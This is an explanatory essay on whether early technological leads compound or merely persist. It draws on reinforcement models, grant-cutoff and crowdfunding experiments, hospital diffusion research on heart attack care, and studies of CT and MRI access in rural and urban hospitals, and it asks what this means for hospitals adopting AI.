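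Suppose the first ball drawn is red. The urn now has two red balls and one blue, so the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being red. The shares move a lot in the early draws and then settle, because one more ball hardly changes an urn that holds a thousand. Before the first draw, every final share for red between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After the first red draw, red's expected share is two-thirds at every later date, so its lead lasts but does not grow on average.

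The lead also becomes harder to undo as the urn fills. If the urn holds two red balls and one blue, adding one blue ball restores equality, but if it holds 200 red and 100 blue, cancelling the same two-to-one lead takes 100 more blue balls.

One colour takes over completely only when reinforcement is stronger than proportional. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After red wins the first draw, its chance in the next is four in five instead of two in three, and there is a 54% probability that blue will never win a draw. Whatever happens early on, one colour eventually wins every remaining draw. Under weaker reinforcement, such as chances proportional to the square root, the shares drift back towards half each. As with the growth rule, exactly proportional feedback preserves a lead, and only stronger feedback enlarges it.

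### Feedback or fixed differences

The term "cumulative advantage" had several meanings by 2006, when the sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich reviewed research on it. In the strict sense, what someone has now causes their later gains. In a looser sense, the term also covers fixed differences, such as family background, that keep producing advantages. A hospital in a rich city has a fixed advantage of this kind, which it would keep even if it lost every early lead.

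Such differences can widen the gap as much as even strong feedback does. In this example, the institution that starts at 110 grows at a continuous rate of 12% a year because it has a better location, while the one that starts at 100 grows at 10%. After five years, the ratio between them is 1.22, the same as when β is 2.

Researchers cannot rerun history with the starting positions swapped to see whether talent or an early lead explains success, and longer records do not solve the problem in general. *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) proves that for any model in which talent explains success, there is a model driven by early events that predicts the same histories. Researchers therefore need cases in which luck or an experimenter determined who got the lead.

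### Grants won and lost by a narrow margin

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found a case of an early lead reinforcing itself in the Netherlands. The main Dutch programme for young scientists ranks proposals by review score and funds those above a strict cutoff. Scores just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so which of these applicants get funded is close to luck. Bol and colleagues compared the lowest-ranked winners of an early-career grant worth €250,000 with the highest-ranked losers.

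Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Excluding the first grant, the winners had received an average of €40,000 more than the losers after four years and about €180,000 more after eight, when their total was more than twice the losers'. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition (28% versus 19%). Applicants with adjacent ranks on the same side of the cutoff showed no such differences, so hidden talent is an unlikely explanation.

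The funding gap grew faster in the second four years than in the first. This may be partly due to the timing of grant competitions, because the largest grants go to more established researchers. The result is strong evidence that a lead causes later gains, but it does not show how the feedback changes as the lead grows.

Much of the gap came from people who stopped competing. 40% of the narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Among applicants, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. The difference in applying therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the winners' advantage, depending on how well the losers who didn't apply would have done. The rest could come from reviewers being impressed by the first grant, or from winners writing better proposals because the first grant gave them time.

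The first grant brought more money and a better chance of a professorship, but Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, a measure that combines the two. The advantage therefore did not come from a better research record. With technology, too, a growing gap in resources does not necessarily mean a growing gap in outcomes.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Researchers later pooled data from six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of funded applicants and 18% of unfunded ones won a later grant, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model of all the applicants still suggested that early funding gave an advantage, mostly because funded applicants applied again more often.

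In a similar US comparison, scientists who narrowly missed a grant later did better on one measure than those who narrowly won. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019, *Early-career setback and future career impact*) followed junior scientists who applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, for a grant that averages $1.3 million over five years. They compared 561 narrow winners with 623 applicants who narrowly missed. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups published about the same number of papers, but 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers in the first five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near-miss group received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH in the first five years, but the difference disappeared in the next five.

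However, missing the grant also raised a scientist's chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, those who remained would look better even if nobody had learned from failing. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing enough of the weakest narrow winners to make the two groups' dropout rates equal, and the near-miss group still did better. That test doesn't rule out the explanation if rejection drove out weak scientists while winners left for reasons unrelated to their ability. In the pooled data from six funders, the near-miss applicants had a citation advantage only among those who applied again, and there was no clear difference when the comparison included everyone near the cutoff.

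The US and Dutch results are less contradictory than they look because the studies covered different groups. Bol and colleagues counted everyone, including people who gave up and received nothing, while Wang and colleagues compared mainly those who carried on. Studies of institutions can run into the same problem. A study of rural hospitals that still run an AI service after five years would miss those that gave it up, and could find that rural hospitals were catching up when the average one had fallen behind.

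### Whether bigger gifts bring bigger rewards

The grant studies compare having a lead with not having one. To learn about β, researchers also need to vary the size of the lead. In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues did this on live websites, after first checking that a random gift helped at all. They donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds projects. According to a University College London release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), 70% of those projects attracted further donations, compared with 39% of the rest. Random gifts also helped on three other sites:

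| Site | Gift | Later success measured | With the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | Review rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | An award to a very productive editor | At least one more award in five months | 40% | 31% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | At least one more signature | 66% | 52% |

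Next, the experimenters varied the gift on Kickstarter, giving some projects nothing, some 1% of their funding goal from one donor, and others 4% from four donors. According to results quoted in *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014), outside donors then gave to 32% of the projects with no gift, 74% of those with one donor and 87% of those with four. The first donor added 42 percentage points. Three more donors added 13, an increase that was not statistically significant. Part of this flattening comes from the measure itself, because a share of 74% can rise by at most 26 points. Still, the pattern does not suggest feedback that strengthens as a lead grows.

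*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports a later experiment that avoided that ceiling by counting signatures. The researchers posted 400 closely similar petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start. Not counting people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures attracted 0.47 more on average, and those that started with 59 attracted 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 given. Petitions that started with nearly twelve times as many signatures gained only 1.7 times as many afterward. Under the growth rule, that ratio implies a β of roughly 0.2, far below the level at which a relative gap widens.

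That estimate covers only the feedback from seeing how many others have signed. Van de Rijt and colleagues could add at most 60 signatures to a petition under their agreement with the site, far too few to put it on the site's list of popular petitions, where many more readers would have seen it. They point out that several kinds of feedback together could have a much stronger effect. A threshold like the popular list, where a slightly larger lead brings much more exposure, could produce the kind of lock-in Arthur described.

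### A prize and the papers that came before it

A further difficulty is that prizes often bring money as well as prestige. Appointment as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US foundation, gives a biologist both. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) isolated prestige by looking only at papers the winners published before their appointment, which the new money could not have improved. They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by strong scientists who had won only early-career awards. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors and had nearly the same citation history up to the appointment.

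The appointment brought the winners' older papers only a small, brief increase in citations. Papers published two years before it showed no visible gain, while those from the year just before received 24 more citations over ten years than the 68 that comparable papers received. Azoulay and colleagues also found that prestige helped more for less eminent scientists and for papers in less prestigious journals, where readers had less other evidence of quality. As with the Kickstarter gifts, the benefit was smaller for those who already had more. Matching provides weaker evidence than a lottery, and the selection panel may have chosen some winners because of those same recent papers.

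Papers that the winners wrote after their appointment received about 10 more citations each than papers by comparable scientists. More than a third of this advantage disappeared when the comparison was limited to papers in the same journal. The winners' later work may also have been better, because they had more money, stronger students and better laboratories. Similarly, a hospital's early lead in AI is likely to last longer if it brings in money for trained staff and good data than if it only attracts attention.

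### When an institution's lead would compound

These models and experiments make persistence much easier to explain than compounding. A technological lead widens the relative gap only if it produces something the institution can reinvest, and if the return on that investment at least keeps pace with the institution's growth. A hospital that saves 1,000 staff hours with an AI model and sends everyone home earlier benefits, but doesn't add to its lead. If the staff spend those hours cleaning records and redesigning procedures so that the next model saves 3,000 hours, the lead reinforces itself. The ratio keeps widening only while each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally larger. Growth has to slow down where the task has a natural limit, such as reading every scan correctly.

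A lead can also compound, even with β at 1, if it permanently raises the leader's growth rate. In the earlier example, a fixed difference in location raised one institution's growth from 10% to 12%. The widening gap would count as true compounding if early access caused the same difference by letting a hospital build a skilled data team that a latecomer could not assemble later. But the latecomer is only delayed if it can hire a consultant who learned the job at the first hospital.

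In competition for something scarce, the follower loses what the leader gains. Merton illustrated this with the French Academy, whose limit of 40 members shut out people as able as those inside. Early-access programmes with about 50 places also shut out organisations as able as those they admit, but this exclusion compounds only if taking part in one programme helps an organisation get into the next. Trained staff, research grants and, in some specialties, patients are scarce too, and an institution that loses them has fewer resources to build on.

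Followers can also widen the gap by giving up, as applicants who narrowly lost in the Netherlands did. A small hospital that fails one supplier's vetting may decide not to apply again, or may disband the team that prepared the application. The larger hospital then pulls ahead even if it learns nothing from its early access. A better model released to everyone a year later does not help the small hospital if it has no staff left who can install it.

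## How late adopters can trail without falling further behind

A hospital that adopts new technology slowly but steadily can stay the same number of years behind the leaders for decades, while one that loses its technical staff may fall further behind every year. The standard economic model of this pattern drew on research into American farmers. Nelson and Phelps (1966) observed in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* that better-educated farmers took up new methods earlier because they could judge from farm journals and official advice which ones would be profitable. A less educated farmer was wise to wait until better-educated friends had succeeded.

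In their model, a follower improves faster the further behind it is:

dA/dt = φ × (T − A)

The frontier is the level of technology that everyone would use if knowledge spread instantly. A follower closes the gap between its own technology and the frontier at a rate that rises with education. When the gap is large, the follower has a lot to copy and advances faster than the frontier. When the gap is small, the follower has little to copy and advances more slowly than the frontier, so the gap settles at the size where both advance at the same pace. In self-reinforcing growth, by contrast, a lead makes the leader advance faster.

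### Why a slow hospital settles at a fixed lag

Skinner and Staiger, in *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care* (2015), applied this model to hospitals in yearly steps. A hospital's level of technology is the sum of all the innovations it uses, each weighted by its benefit and by the share of suitable patients who receive it. The frontier is the level a hospital would reach if it gave every innovation to every suitable patient. Each year the frontier advances by an amount α (alpha), and the hospital closes a fraction p of its distance to the frontier. The lag follows in five steps:

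1. At the end of one year, the hospital is a distance G behind.
2. The frontier advances by α, so the distance becomes G + α.
3. The hospital closes a fraction p of that distance, which leaves (1 − p) × (G + α).
4. The distance has settled when it is the same as a year earlier, so G = (1 − p) × (G + α). Solving for G gives G = α × (1 − p)/p.
5. Since the frontier advances by α a year, dividing G by α gives the lag in years, (1 − p)/p.

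A hospital that closes 20% of its gap with the frontier each year (p = 20%) settles 0.8/0.2 = 4 years behind. If the frontier advances one point a year, the gap grows from 4 points to 5, and the hospital then closes a fifth of it, returning it to 4. At p = 5%, the hospital settles 19 years behind, because it closes only a twentieth of the 20 points it faces each year. A one-point increase in p helps slow hospitals most. Raising p from 5% to 6% shortens the lag by more than three years, while raising it from 20% to 21% shortens it by about three months.

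The formula also implies that only a lasting increase in p shortens the lag permanently. If a donor brought the hospital with p at 20% to the frontier once, without raising p, it would be 2.7 years behind again after five years and would eventually settle at 4 years behind.

Any single innovation eventually reaches nearly everyone. Twenty years after a treatment appears, a hospital with p at 10% gives it to 88% of suitable patients, and one with p at 5% gives it to 64%. After sixty years, the shares are above 99% and about 95%. The slow hospital catches up on each old treatment while new ones keep arriving, so its total lag stays the same. The lag of about three months between open-weight AI models and the best ones is a poor measure of how far behind a hospital is, because that lag ends when a model becomes available, while p also covers the time the hospital takes to bring it to its patients.

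### When the frontier speeds up

The settled distance is the frontier's yearly advance, α, multiplied by the lag in years. If α doubles and p stays the same, the settled distance doubles too, and the lag eventually returns to its original length. In the table, a hospital with p at 20% has settled 4 points behind a frontier that advances one point a year. From year 0, the frontier advances two points a year instead.

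| Year | Frontier | Hospital | Absolute gap | Frontier divided by hospital | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 22 | 17.2 | 4.8 | 1.28 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 26 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 1.30 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 23.3 | 6.7 | 1.29 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 32.4 | 7.6 | 1.23 | 3.8 |

The absolute gap grows every year toward 8 points. The ratio rises for about three years and then falls. The lag shortens at first, because the hospital is still catching up with the slower progress of earlier years, and then returns to 4.

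In this example, the frontier sped up for reasons unrelated to the gap between hospitals, and the slow hospital still closes a fifth of its distance to the frontier every year, so no hospital's lead reinforces itself. A researcher who watched only the first three years would see both the absolute and the relative gap widen, and might conclude that early access compounds. Frontier AI has been improving quickly, so a gap that grows for two or three years after hospitals start using it could have the same cause. To distinguish this from compounding, researchers would have to see whether the gap levels off once the frontier's pace steadies.

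The relative gap can also rise permanently if the frontier speeds up. In Nelson and Phelps's version, the frontier grows by a constant percentage, and its lead, as a share of the follower's level, settles at its growth rate divided by the follower's catch-up rate, φ. With φ at 20% a year, an increase in frontier growth from 5% to 10% a year widens the lead from 25% to 50%, where it stays. Faster frontier growth also makes education more valuable, because a slow learner misses more.

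A real hospital might respond to a faster frontier by adopting faster, but only if it knows what it is missing. In Skinner and Staiger's full model, each hospital chooses p by weighing the cost of faster adoption against the lives it would save. When the gap is larger, faster adoption would save more lives, so p should increase somewhat and the gap should less than double.

### Heart attack treatment from 1986 to 2004

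Skinner and Staiger tested the model on 2.8 million heart attack patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Heart attacks suit the test because nearly everyone who survives the first attack goes to hospital, usually the nearest one, so patients can rarely choose the best one. Survival is also easy to measure, and the researchers adjusted it for age, sex, race, other illnesses and the location of the heart attack.

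They judged each hospital's speed by its use of three effective treatments in 1994 and 1995:

- **Aspirin** limits clotting. It had been in standard treatment guidelines since 1988.
- **Beta blockers** reduce the demands on the heart. They cost pennies per dose, and a 1985 review of trials had found that they could cut deaths by about a quarter.
- **Reperfusion** within 12 hours restores the blood flow, either with clot-dissolving drugs or by opening the artery with a small balloon.

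Hospitals that adopted one of these quickly tended to adopt the others quickly too, so Skinner and Staiger combined them into one measure and used it to divide 2,999 hospitals into five groups.

| | Fastest fifth | Slowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given aspirin | 90% | 65% |
| Patients given beta blockers | 66% | 31% |
| Patients given reperfusion within 12 hours | 22% | 15% |
| Major teaching hospitals | 45% | 6% |
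| Average number of Medicare heart attack patients | 91 | 67 |

One-year survival was 2.7 percentage points higher in the fastest fifth of hospitals than in the slowest fifth, a gap almost a third as large as the total improvement in survival over the period. The slowest hospitals were roughly five to ten years behind the fastest, which is about what the formula gives if p is 10% for the fastest and 5% for the slowest. Skinner and Staiger's 2009 working paper estimated the survival gap at 3.3 points, so the gap's exact size depends on the method.

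Hospitals that use aspirin promptly may also have better nurses or cleaner wards, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of treatment. When Skinner and Staiger multiplied the differences in treatment by the benefits measured in clinical trials, they got an expected survival gap of 3.9 points, so the treatments alone could account for the whole observed gap.

The slow hospitals did not catch up. Survival varied about as much across hospitals in 2004 as in 1986, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points compared with 4.3. Skinner and Staiger also looked at hospitals whose speed of adoption changed. They measured later speed by the use of drug-eluting stents, which US regulators approved in 2003. These small mesh tubes hold an artery open and release a drug to stop it from narrowing again.

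| Group in 1994–95 | Group in 2003–04 | Survival in 1994–95 | Survival in 2003–04 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | Slowest fifth | 65.2% | 69.1% | 3.9 |
| Fastest fifth | Fastest fifth | 68.4% | 71.9% | 3.5 |
| Slowest fifth | Fastest fifth | 65.5% | 71.0% | 5.5 |
| Fastest fifth | Slowest fifth | 68.6% | 70.1% | 1.5 |

Hospitals that stayed slow and hospitals that stayed fast improved by nearly the same amount, as the model predicts. The survival gap between them narrowed from 3.2 points to 2.8, and the slow group's death rate was 1.10 times the fast group's in both periods, so the choice of measure makes little difference here. If an early lead had compounded, the gap should have widened over those nine years.

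An early lead also did not protect hospitals that slowed down. They gained about a quarter as much as hospitals that sped up, and in 2003–04 their survival rate was slightly lower than that of hospitals that had once been slow, though that difference could be due to chance. The result is consistent with a hospital's current speed mattering more than its head start. It does not show why some hospitals sped up, and the cause may have improved their care in other ways too.

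The researchers left out hospitals that closed during the period and those with fewer than five heart attack patients in a year, so the results may overstate how well slow hospitals kept pace.

### Knowledge, money and the wrong technology

Lack of money cannot explain why a hospital fails to give its patients aspirin. In 2000–01, well over a decade after the evidence for beta blockers appeared, their use in the median US state was still 68%. Skinner and Staiger concluded that the main difficulty was learning which treatments worked and organising staff to use them. They calculated that doctors behaved as if moving up one fifth in the ranking took effort worth $11,200 a year from each of them.

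Two further results support this conclusion. Hospitals whose adoption speed was one standard deviation higher had survival rates 1.4 percentage points higher, about the same benefit as doubling the medical resources spent on each patient. Skinner and Staiger also studied three treatments with weaker or doubtful benefits: bypass surgery, late balloon procedures and lidocaine, which doctors suspected by the late 1980s of raising deaths. Hospitals quick to use aspirin and beta blockers were mostly not the ones quick to operate. The fifth of hospitals that adopted these cheap, effective drugs fastest had survival rates 2.6 points higher than the slowest fifth. The advantage was 0.9 points for hospitals that were quick to adopt the procedures, and many of those hospitals also kept using lidocaine.

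Skinner and Staiger chose treatments that nearly every hospital could afford, so their study was unlikely to find that capital was the main obstacle. Even in their data, 74% of the fastest hospitals implanted stents in 2003–04, compared with only 32% of the slowest. Stenting requires a specially equipped laboratory. Like the drugs they studied, an AI service billed by the token costs a hospital little to start using, but connecting it to patient records may take money as well as knowledge.

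After hospitals' rates of beta blocker use became public, nearly all heart attack patients eventually received the drugs, and officials stopped using those rates as a measure because they no longer distinguished good hospitals from bad ones. Publishing the figures gave hospitals a reason to change without giving them any new technology.

Faster adoption helps patients only if the technology works for them. *Misperception and Technology Adoption* (Comin, Skinner and Staiger, 2018) examined implantable defibrillators, devices that shock a heart back into rhythm after it suddenly stops. US use nearly doubled between 2002 and 2005, after doctors began implanting them in patients who had never had a cardiac arrest. In Terre Haute, Indiana, use more than quadrupled in two years. Patients who got the device from the heaviest users were more likely to die afterwards, even after the study adjusted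 for how ill they were.

Comin and colleagues attribute this to doctors who overestimated their own skill or the value of the device and implanted it in patients who stood to gain little. The most overconfident hospitals also cut back fastest. A hospital that leads in using a new technology can therefore have worse outcomes than others, and a cautious follower may avoid its mistakes.

### Followers below a threshold

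In the models so far, even the slowest follower ends up growing as fast as the frontier, because its catch-up gets stronger without limit as it falls behind. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared that assumption with one in which catch-up has a ceiling. They wrote about countries and measured technology by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The two versions are:

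Unlimited catch-up: follower's growth = g + c × (leader's level/follower's level − 1)

Limited catch-up: follower's growth = g + c × (1 − follower's level/leader's level)

Here g is the follower's growth from its own innovation, and c is the strength of its catch-up. Both rise with education. When the follower is at a tenth of the leader's level, the bracketed term is 9 in the first version and 0.9 in the second. In the second version, the term can never exceed 1, so the follower's growth cannot exceed g + c. If that sum is below the leader's rate of innovation, the follower's level shrinks towards zero as a share of the leader's.

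Suppose a leader grows at 3% a year and a follower would grow at 1% on its own (g). If catch-up can add at most 4 percentage points a year (c), the follower settles at half the leader's level, where catch-up adds 2 points and both grow at 3%. If c is only 1.5 points, the follower can never grow faster than 2.5% and keeps falling further behind. Catch-up might have a ceiling because the newest technology does not suit a distant follower. A diagnostic system that relies on a teaching hospital's scanners and specialists, for example, may be of little use to a clinic that has neither.

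Benhabib and Spiegel fitted a general equation that includes both versions to 84 countries' growth between 1960 and 1995. The results favoured limited catch-up, though only with weak statistical confidence. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. They note that this is not a formal test, because they estimated the threshold from the same growth records. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans were better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

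This divergence is not compounding either. Whether a follower is above the threshold depends on g, c and the leader's rate of innovation, so the size of the leader's head start doesn't affect whether the follower keeps up or falls behind. Even a follower that started level with the leader would fall behind if it were below the threshold. Unequal access would compound the gap if falling behind also lowered c, for example because a hospital's best technicians left for a better-equipped employer. In a later model, from Stokey's *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012), an economy's policies and starting point determine whether it keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level of technology.

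### Technology that arrives everywhere but gets less use

The gap between countries in access to technologies and the gap in how intensively they use them have moved in opposite directions, according to estimates in Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). The paper covers 25 technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. Comin and Mestieri plotted each technology's use over time in each country. A curve shifted to the right meant the technology arrived later. A curve that stayed lower after the early growth meant that, allowing for its income, the country used the technology less intensively.

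The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 130 years for spindles, invented in 1779, and 6 years for the internet. For each later year of invention, the lag shrank by about 0.76% in Western countries and 1.06% in the rest. On these trends, non-Western countries adopted a technology invented in 1820 about 42 years after Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 three or four years after.

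Intensity of use diverged over the same period. For a technology invented in 1820, non-Western countries' intensity was about 55% of the Western level, and it fell by 0.5% for each later year of invention. The trend implies about 24% for a technology invented in 1983. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the changes in lags and intensity together account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Long lags were important in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth.

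The researchers inferred these lags from the shape of the curves, not from recorded dates of first use, and discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. They still found a widening gap in intensity in their other checks. When they removed the correction for late arrival, the decline was 0.37% a year instead of 0.5%. The decline might have been a single drop around 1860, though a steady decline fitted the data better.

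Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged, so their result isn't evidence that early adopters' leads caused the divergence. Poor roads, scarce credit and political obstacles could all have kept use low. Similarly, every hospital could get each new AI model within months, and some could still use it far more than others.

### Why the gap between firms widened

Research on companies comes closer to comparing institutions, and it shows that lagging firms' ability to catch up has weakened. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest, across 24 OECD countries from 1997 to 2014. During the 2000s, productivity grew strongly among the leaders but slowly among the other firms.

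Other firms' rate of catching up also fell markedly over the period. In the hospital formula, a fall in p from 20% to 10% lengthens the lag from 4 years to 9, and the gap widens throughout the adjustment even if the leaders do nothing new. Slower catch-up could therefore cause much of the divergence without any self-reinforcing lead.

Other results suggest that success helps leading firms extend their lead. The gap grew most in information and communication services, where serving another customer costs very little. Leading firms' market share also rose most in those services, and the top 2% of firms pulled away from the top 5% and 10%. Firms at the frontier also became more likely to stay there. These patterns are consistent with larger size helping firms grow further, but Andrews and colleagues did not isolate the effect of an early lead from that of better management or products.

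Their measurements have several weaknesses. They calculated productivity from revenue, so a firm that raises its prices looks more productive even if its work has not improved. They estimated this effect and found that growing market power in services accounted for less than a third of the divergence. They picked the top 5% again each year, so a widening gap does not mean that the same firms kept gaining. The US data come mostly from publicly listed companies, and the sample in every country includes only firms that averaged more than 20 employees, so the smallest laggards are missing. They also left out hospitals, schools and public administration.

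Competition rules appear to affect how far lagging firms fall behind. The gap widened more in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. Andrews and colleagues suggest that weaker competition gives firms less reason to adopt the best technology and practices. Hospitals had a similarly weak incentive before the figures on beta blockers became public, because heart attack patients rarely chose where the ambulance took them.

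## CT and MRI scanners in large and small hospitals

Hospitals have been buying medical scanners for about half a century, long enough for researchers to see whether late buyers caught up. A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-rays from many angles and combines them by computer into cross-sectional images of the body. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner uses magnetic fields and radio waves to make images that show soft tissue especially well. A modern machine costs more than €2 million, as Dreger, Langhoff and Henschke note in *Adoption of large-scale medical equipment* (2021). The hospital must also adapt a room for it, maintain it and staff it.

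### Which hospitals bought first

Large hospitals tended to get new equipment first even before CT spread. *Adoption of telemedicine* (Zanaboni and Wootton, 2012) summarises Russell's research on five technologies, including intensive care units, in US hospitals from 1953 to 1974, which found that larger hospitals started adopting them earlier and did so faster. The paper also describes Hillman and Schwartz's study of the first four years of CT and of MRI in the United States. At first, manufacturers could not meet demand. MRI arrived about a decade after CT and spread more slowly. CT had been far better and safer than earlier ways of looking inside the body, whereas MRI had to compete with CT, cost much more and relied on unfamiliar technology. Government regulation also slowed hospitals' purchases of MRI.

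Haddock and Begun (1988), in *The Diffusion of Two Diagnostic Technologies among Hospitals in New York State*, compared CT with the automated chemistry analyser, a laboratory machine. The spread of both fitted an S-shaped logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when written this way:

ln(P/(K − P)) = a + b × t

P is the share of hospitals that have the machine at time t, K is the share that will eventually have it, a sets the starting point and b is the speed of adoption. Going from a tenth of the final share to nine-tenths takes about 4.4/b years, or almost nine years if b is 0.5 and just over four if b is 1. In New York, b was higher for CT, which was expensive and regulated, than for the analyser, which was cheap and unregulated. Zanaboni and Wootton conclude that a technology's advantages for its users affect how fast it spreads far more than regulation does.

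Hospitals with many admissions and links to a medical school led in adopting both CT and MRI scanners. Fixed differences in size and status could explain this pattern, even if adopting one technology early did nothing to widen a hospital's lead. The adoption curves describe the state as a whole, and their ceiling, K, may be well below 100% of hospitals, so a good fit does not show that small hospitals caught up.

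In Germany, size and university status still strongly affected which hospitals had scanners decades later. Between 2010 and 2017, the number of hospital sites with CT rose from 1,321 to 1,583, and the number with MRI rose from 970 to 1,279. Dreger and colleagues found that a site was less likely to get a scanner if more nearby sites already had one, so an early buyer may discourage its neighbours from buying. That can be harmless for patients when the other scanner is half an hour away by car, the distance the researchers used for CT.

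Money affected adoption too. Baker's *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* examined health maintenance organisations (HMOs), US insurers that tightly control the care they pay for. In areas where HMOs gained a larger share of the market, hospitals adopted MRI more slowly between 1983 and 1993. Areas with many HMO members also had markedly fewer MRI scans.

In *Adoption and Spread of New Imaging Technology*, Ladapo, Horwitz and colleagues (2009) studied a later generation of CT scanner, the 64-slice machine, which records up to 64 cross-sections per rotation, fast enough to look for blockages in the arteries of a beating heart. Hospitals that bought it early treated more heart patients and had higher operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs. Their lead would reinforce itself only if the scanner also raised those margins and so helped pay for the next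 one. Ladapo and colleagues judged the purchases premature because there was little evidence on the machine's role in heart care, so a hospital that waited may have lost very little.

### Rural scanners in Canada and the United States

Small rural hospitals have had much less access to scanners in Canada than in the United States. *Rural versus urban academic hospital mortality following stroke in Canada* (Fleet, Bussières and colleagues, 2018) covers 286 rural hospitals outside Quebec and the northern territories. Of these, 11% had CT available in the hospital day and night, and 1% had MRI. All 24 urban academic hospitals in the study had both. For US critical access hospitals, which have no more than 25 inpatient beds, the paper cites a 2008 report that found CT in 95% and MRI in 83%. The MRI figures are harder to compare, because the American one probably includes mobile scanners that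 visit on certain days.

US payment rules may explain part of the difference. A scanner costs nearly as much to own and staff when idle as when busy, so each scan costs more at a hospital that does fewer scans. According to *CT and MRI Examination Volumes in Canada*, from Canada's Drug Agency, a rural CT machine performs an average of 7,984 examinations a year and an urban one 13,600. If each machine costs $800,000 a year to run, a scan costs about $100 at the rural hospital and $59 at the urban one. If insurers pay both hospitals $70 per scan, the urban hospital makes about $150,000 a year and the rural one loses about $240,000.

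Medicare pays most US hospitals prices it sets in advance. It pays critical access hospitals, a category created in 1997, 101% of what it costs them to treat its patients. If Medicare patients get half of the rural hospital's scans, Medicare pays about $404,000 towards the scanner instead of $279,000, which cuts the hospital's loss roughly in half. Other insurers or local taxpayers still have to cover the rest.

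These payment rules can't be the whole explanation, since rural hospitals were acquiring imaging equipment before 1997. *Rural radiology: who is producing images and who is reading them* found that radiology technology had already spread widely through rural communities in one US region by 1994, at different rates in large and small hospitals. To isolate the rules' effect, researchers would need to compare hospitals that joined the programme with similar ones that did not, before and after 1997.

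Canadian officials decide where to put new scanners based partly on population and distance. Canada's Drug Agency's *Planning for the Introduction of New CT Services* (2025) surveyed senior imaging officials in nine provinces, who mentioned the size of the local population more often than any other factor. One official required at least 20,000 people in the area, and another said planners had traditionally used a distance of 100 km from the nearest scanner. Under rules like these, a small hospital may never get a scanner.

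Quebec's experience shows that rural hospitals can have CT scanners under universal public insurance. Fleet, Pelletier and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Access to Services in Rural Emergency Departments*, found CT in 20 of Quebec's 26 rural emergency departments (77%) between 2010 and 2013, compared with 9 of Ontario's 62 (15%). None of these departments had MRI. Quebec spent slightly less per person on health care ($5,469 a year, compared with $5,849 in Ontario), and people in its rural towns had lower incomes. However, Quebec had a government guide that recommended a local CT scanner for emergency departments with more than 10,000 visits a year by patients who needed a stretcher.

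The guide is a plausible cause of the difference, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Quebec's rural departments were busier, averaging about 19,300 visits a year to Ontario's 13,400, so each scanner would have served more patients. Ontario had more than twice as many rural hospitals to equip and a provincial service that helped doctors arrange care for critically ill patients elsewhere. Fleet, Turgeon-Pelchat and colleagues (2026) report in *Rural Emergency 360°* that in 2016–17, 16 of 26 rural emergency departments in Quebec (62%) had CT around the clock and two (8%) had MRI. The fall in the CT figure from 77% does not show that hospitals lost scanners, because the two studies used different criteria to select departments.

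### Newer machines and limited hours

Canada acquired many more scanners after 2007, but rural access still looks poor. By 2022–23 the country had gone from 419 to 560 CT machines and from 222 to 432 MRI machines. In 2025 Canada's Drug Agency reported that fewer than 20% of rural hospitals nationally had CT access. The share was as low as 3% in some jurisdictions and above 70% in Quebec. The agency took these percentages from earlier research, so they may not reflect recent purchases.

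Even a rural hospital with a scanner may not be able to use it at night. *CT and MRI Services in Urban, Rural, and Remote Settings*, from Canada's Drug Agency, reports that 68 of the 121 urban CT sites that answered the question in the 2022–23 survey operated around the clock (56%), compared with 22 of 80 rural sites (28%). For MRI, the figures were 22 of 102 urban sites and 1 of 27 rural sites. These sites all had scanners, so the difference in hours adds to the difference in ownership. Only about half of Canada's CT sites answered, and some may have left out scanners that on-call staff can start at night.

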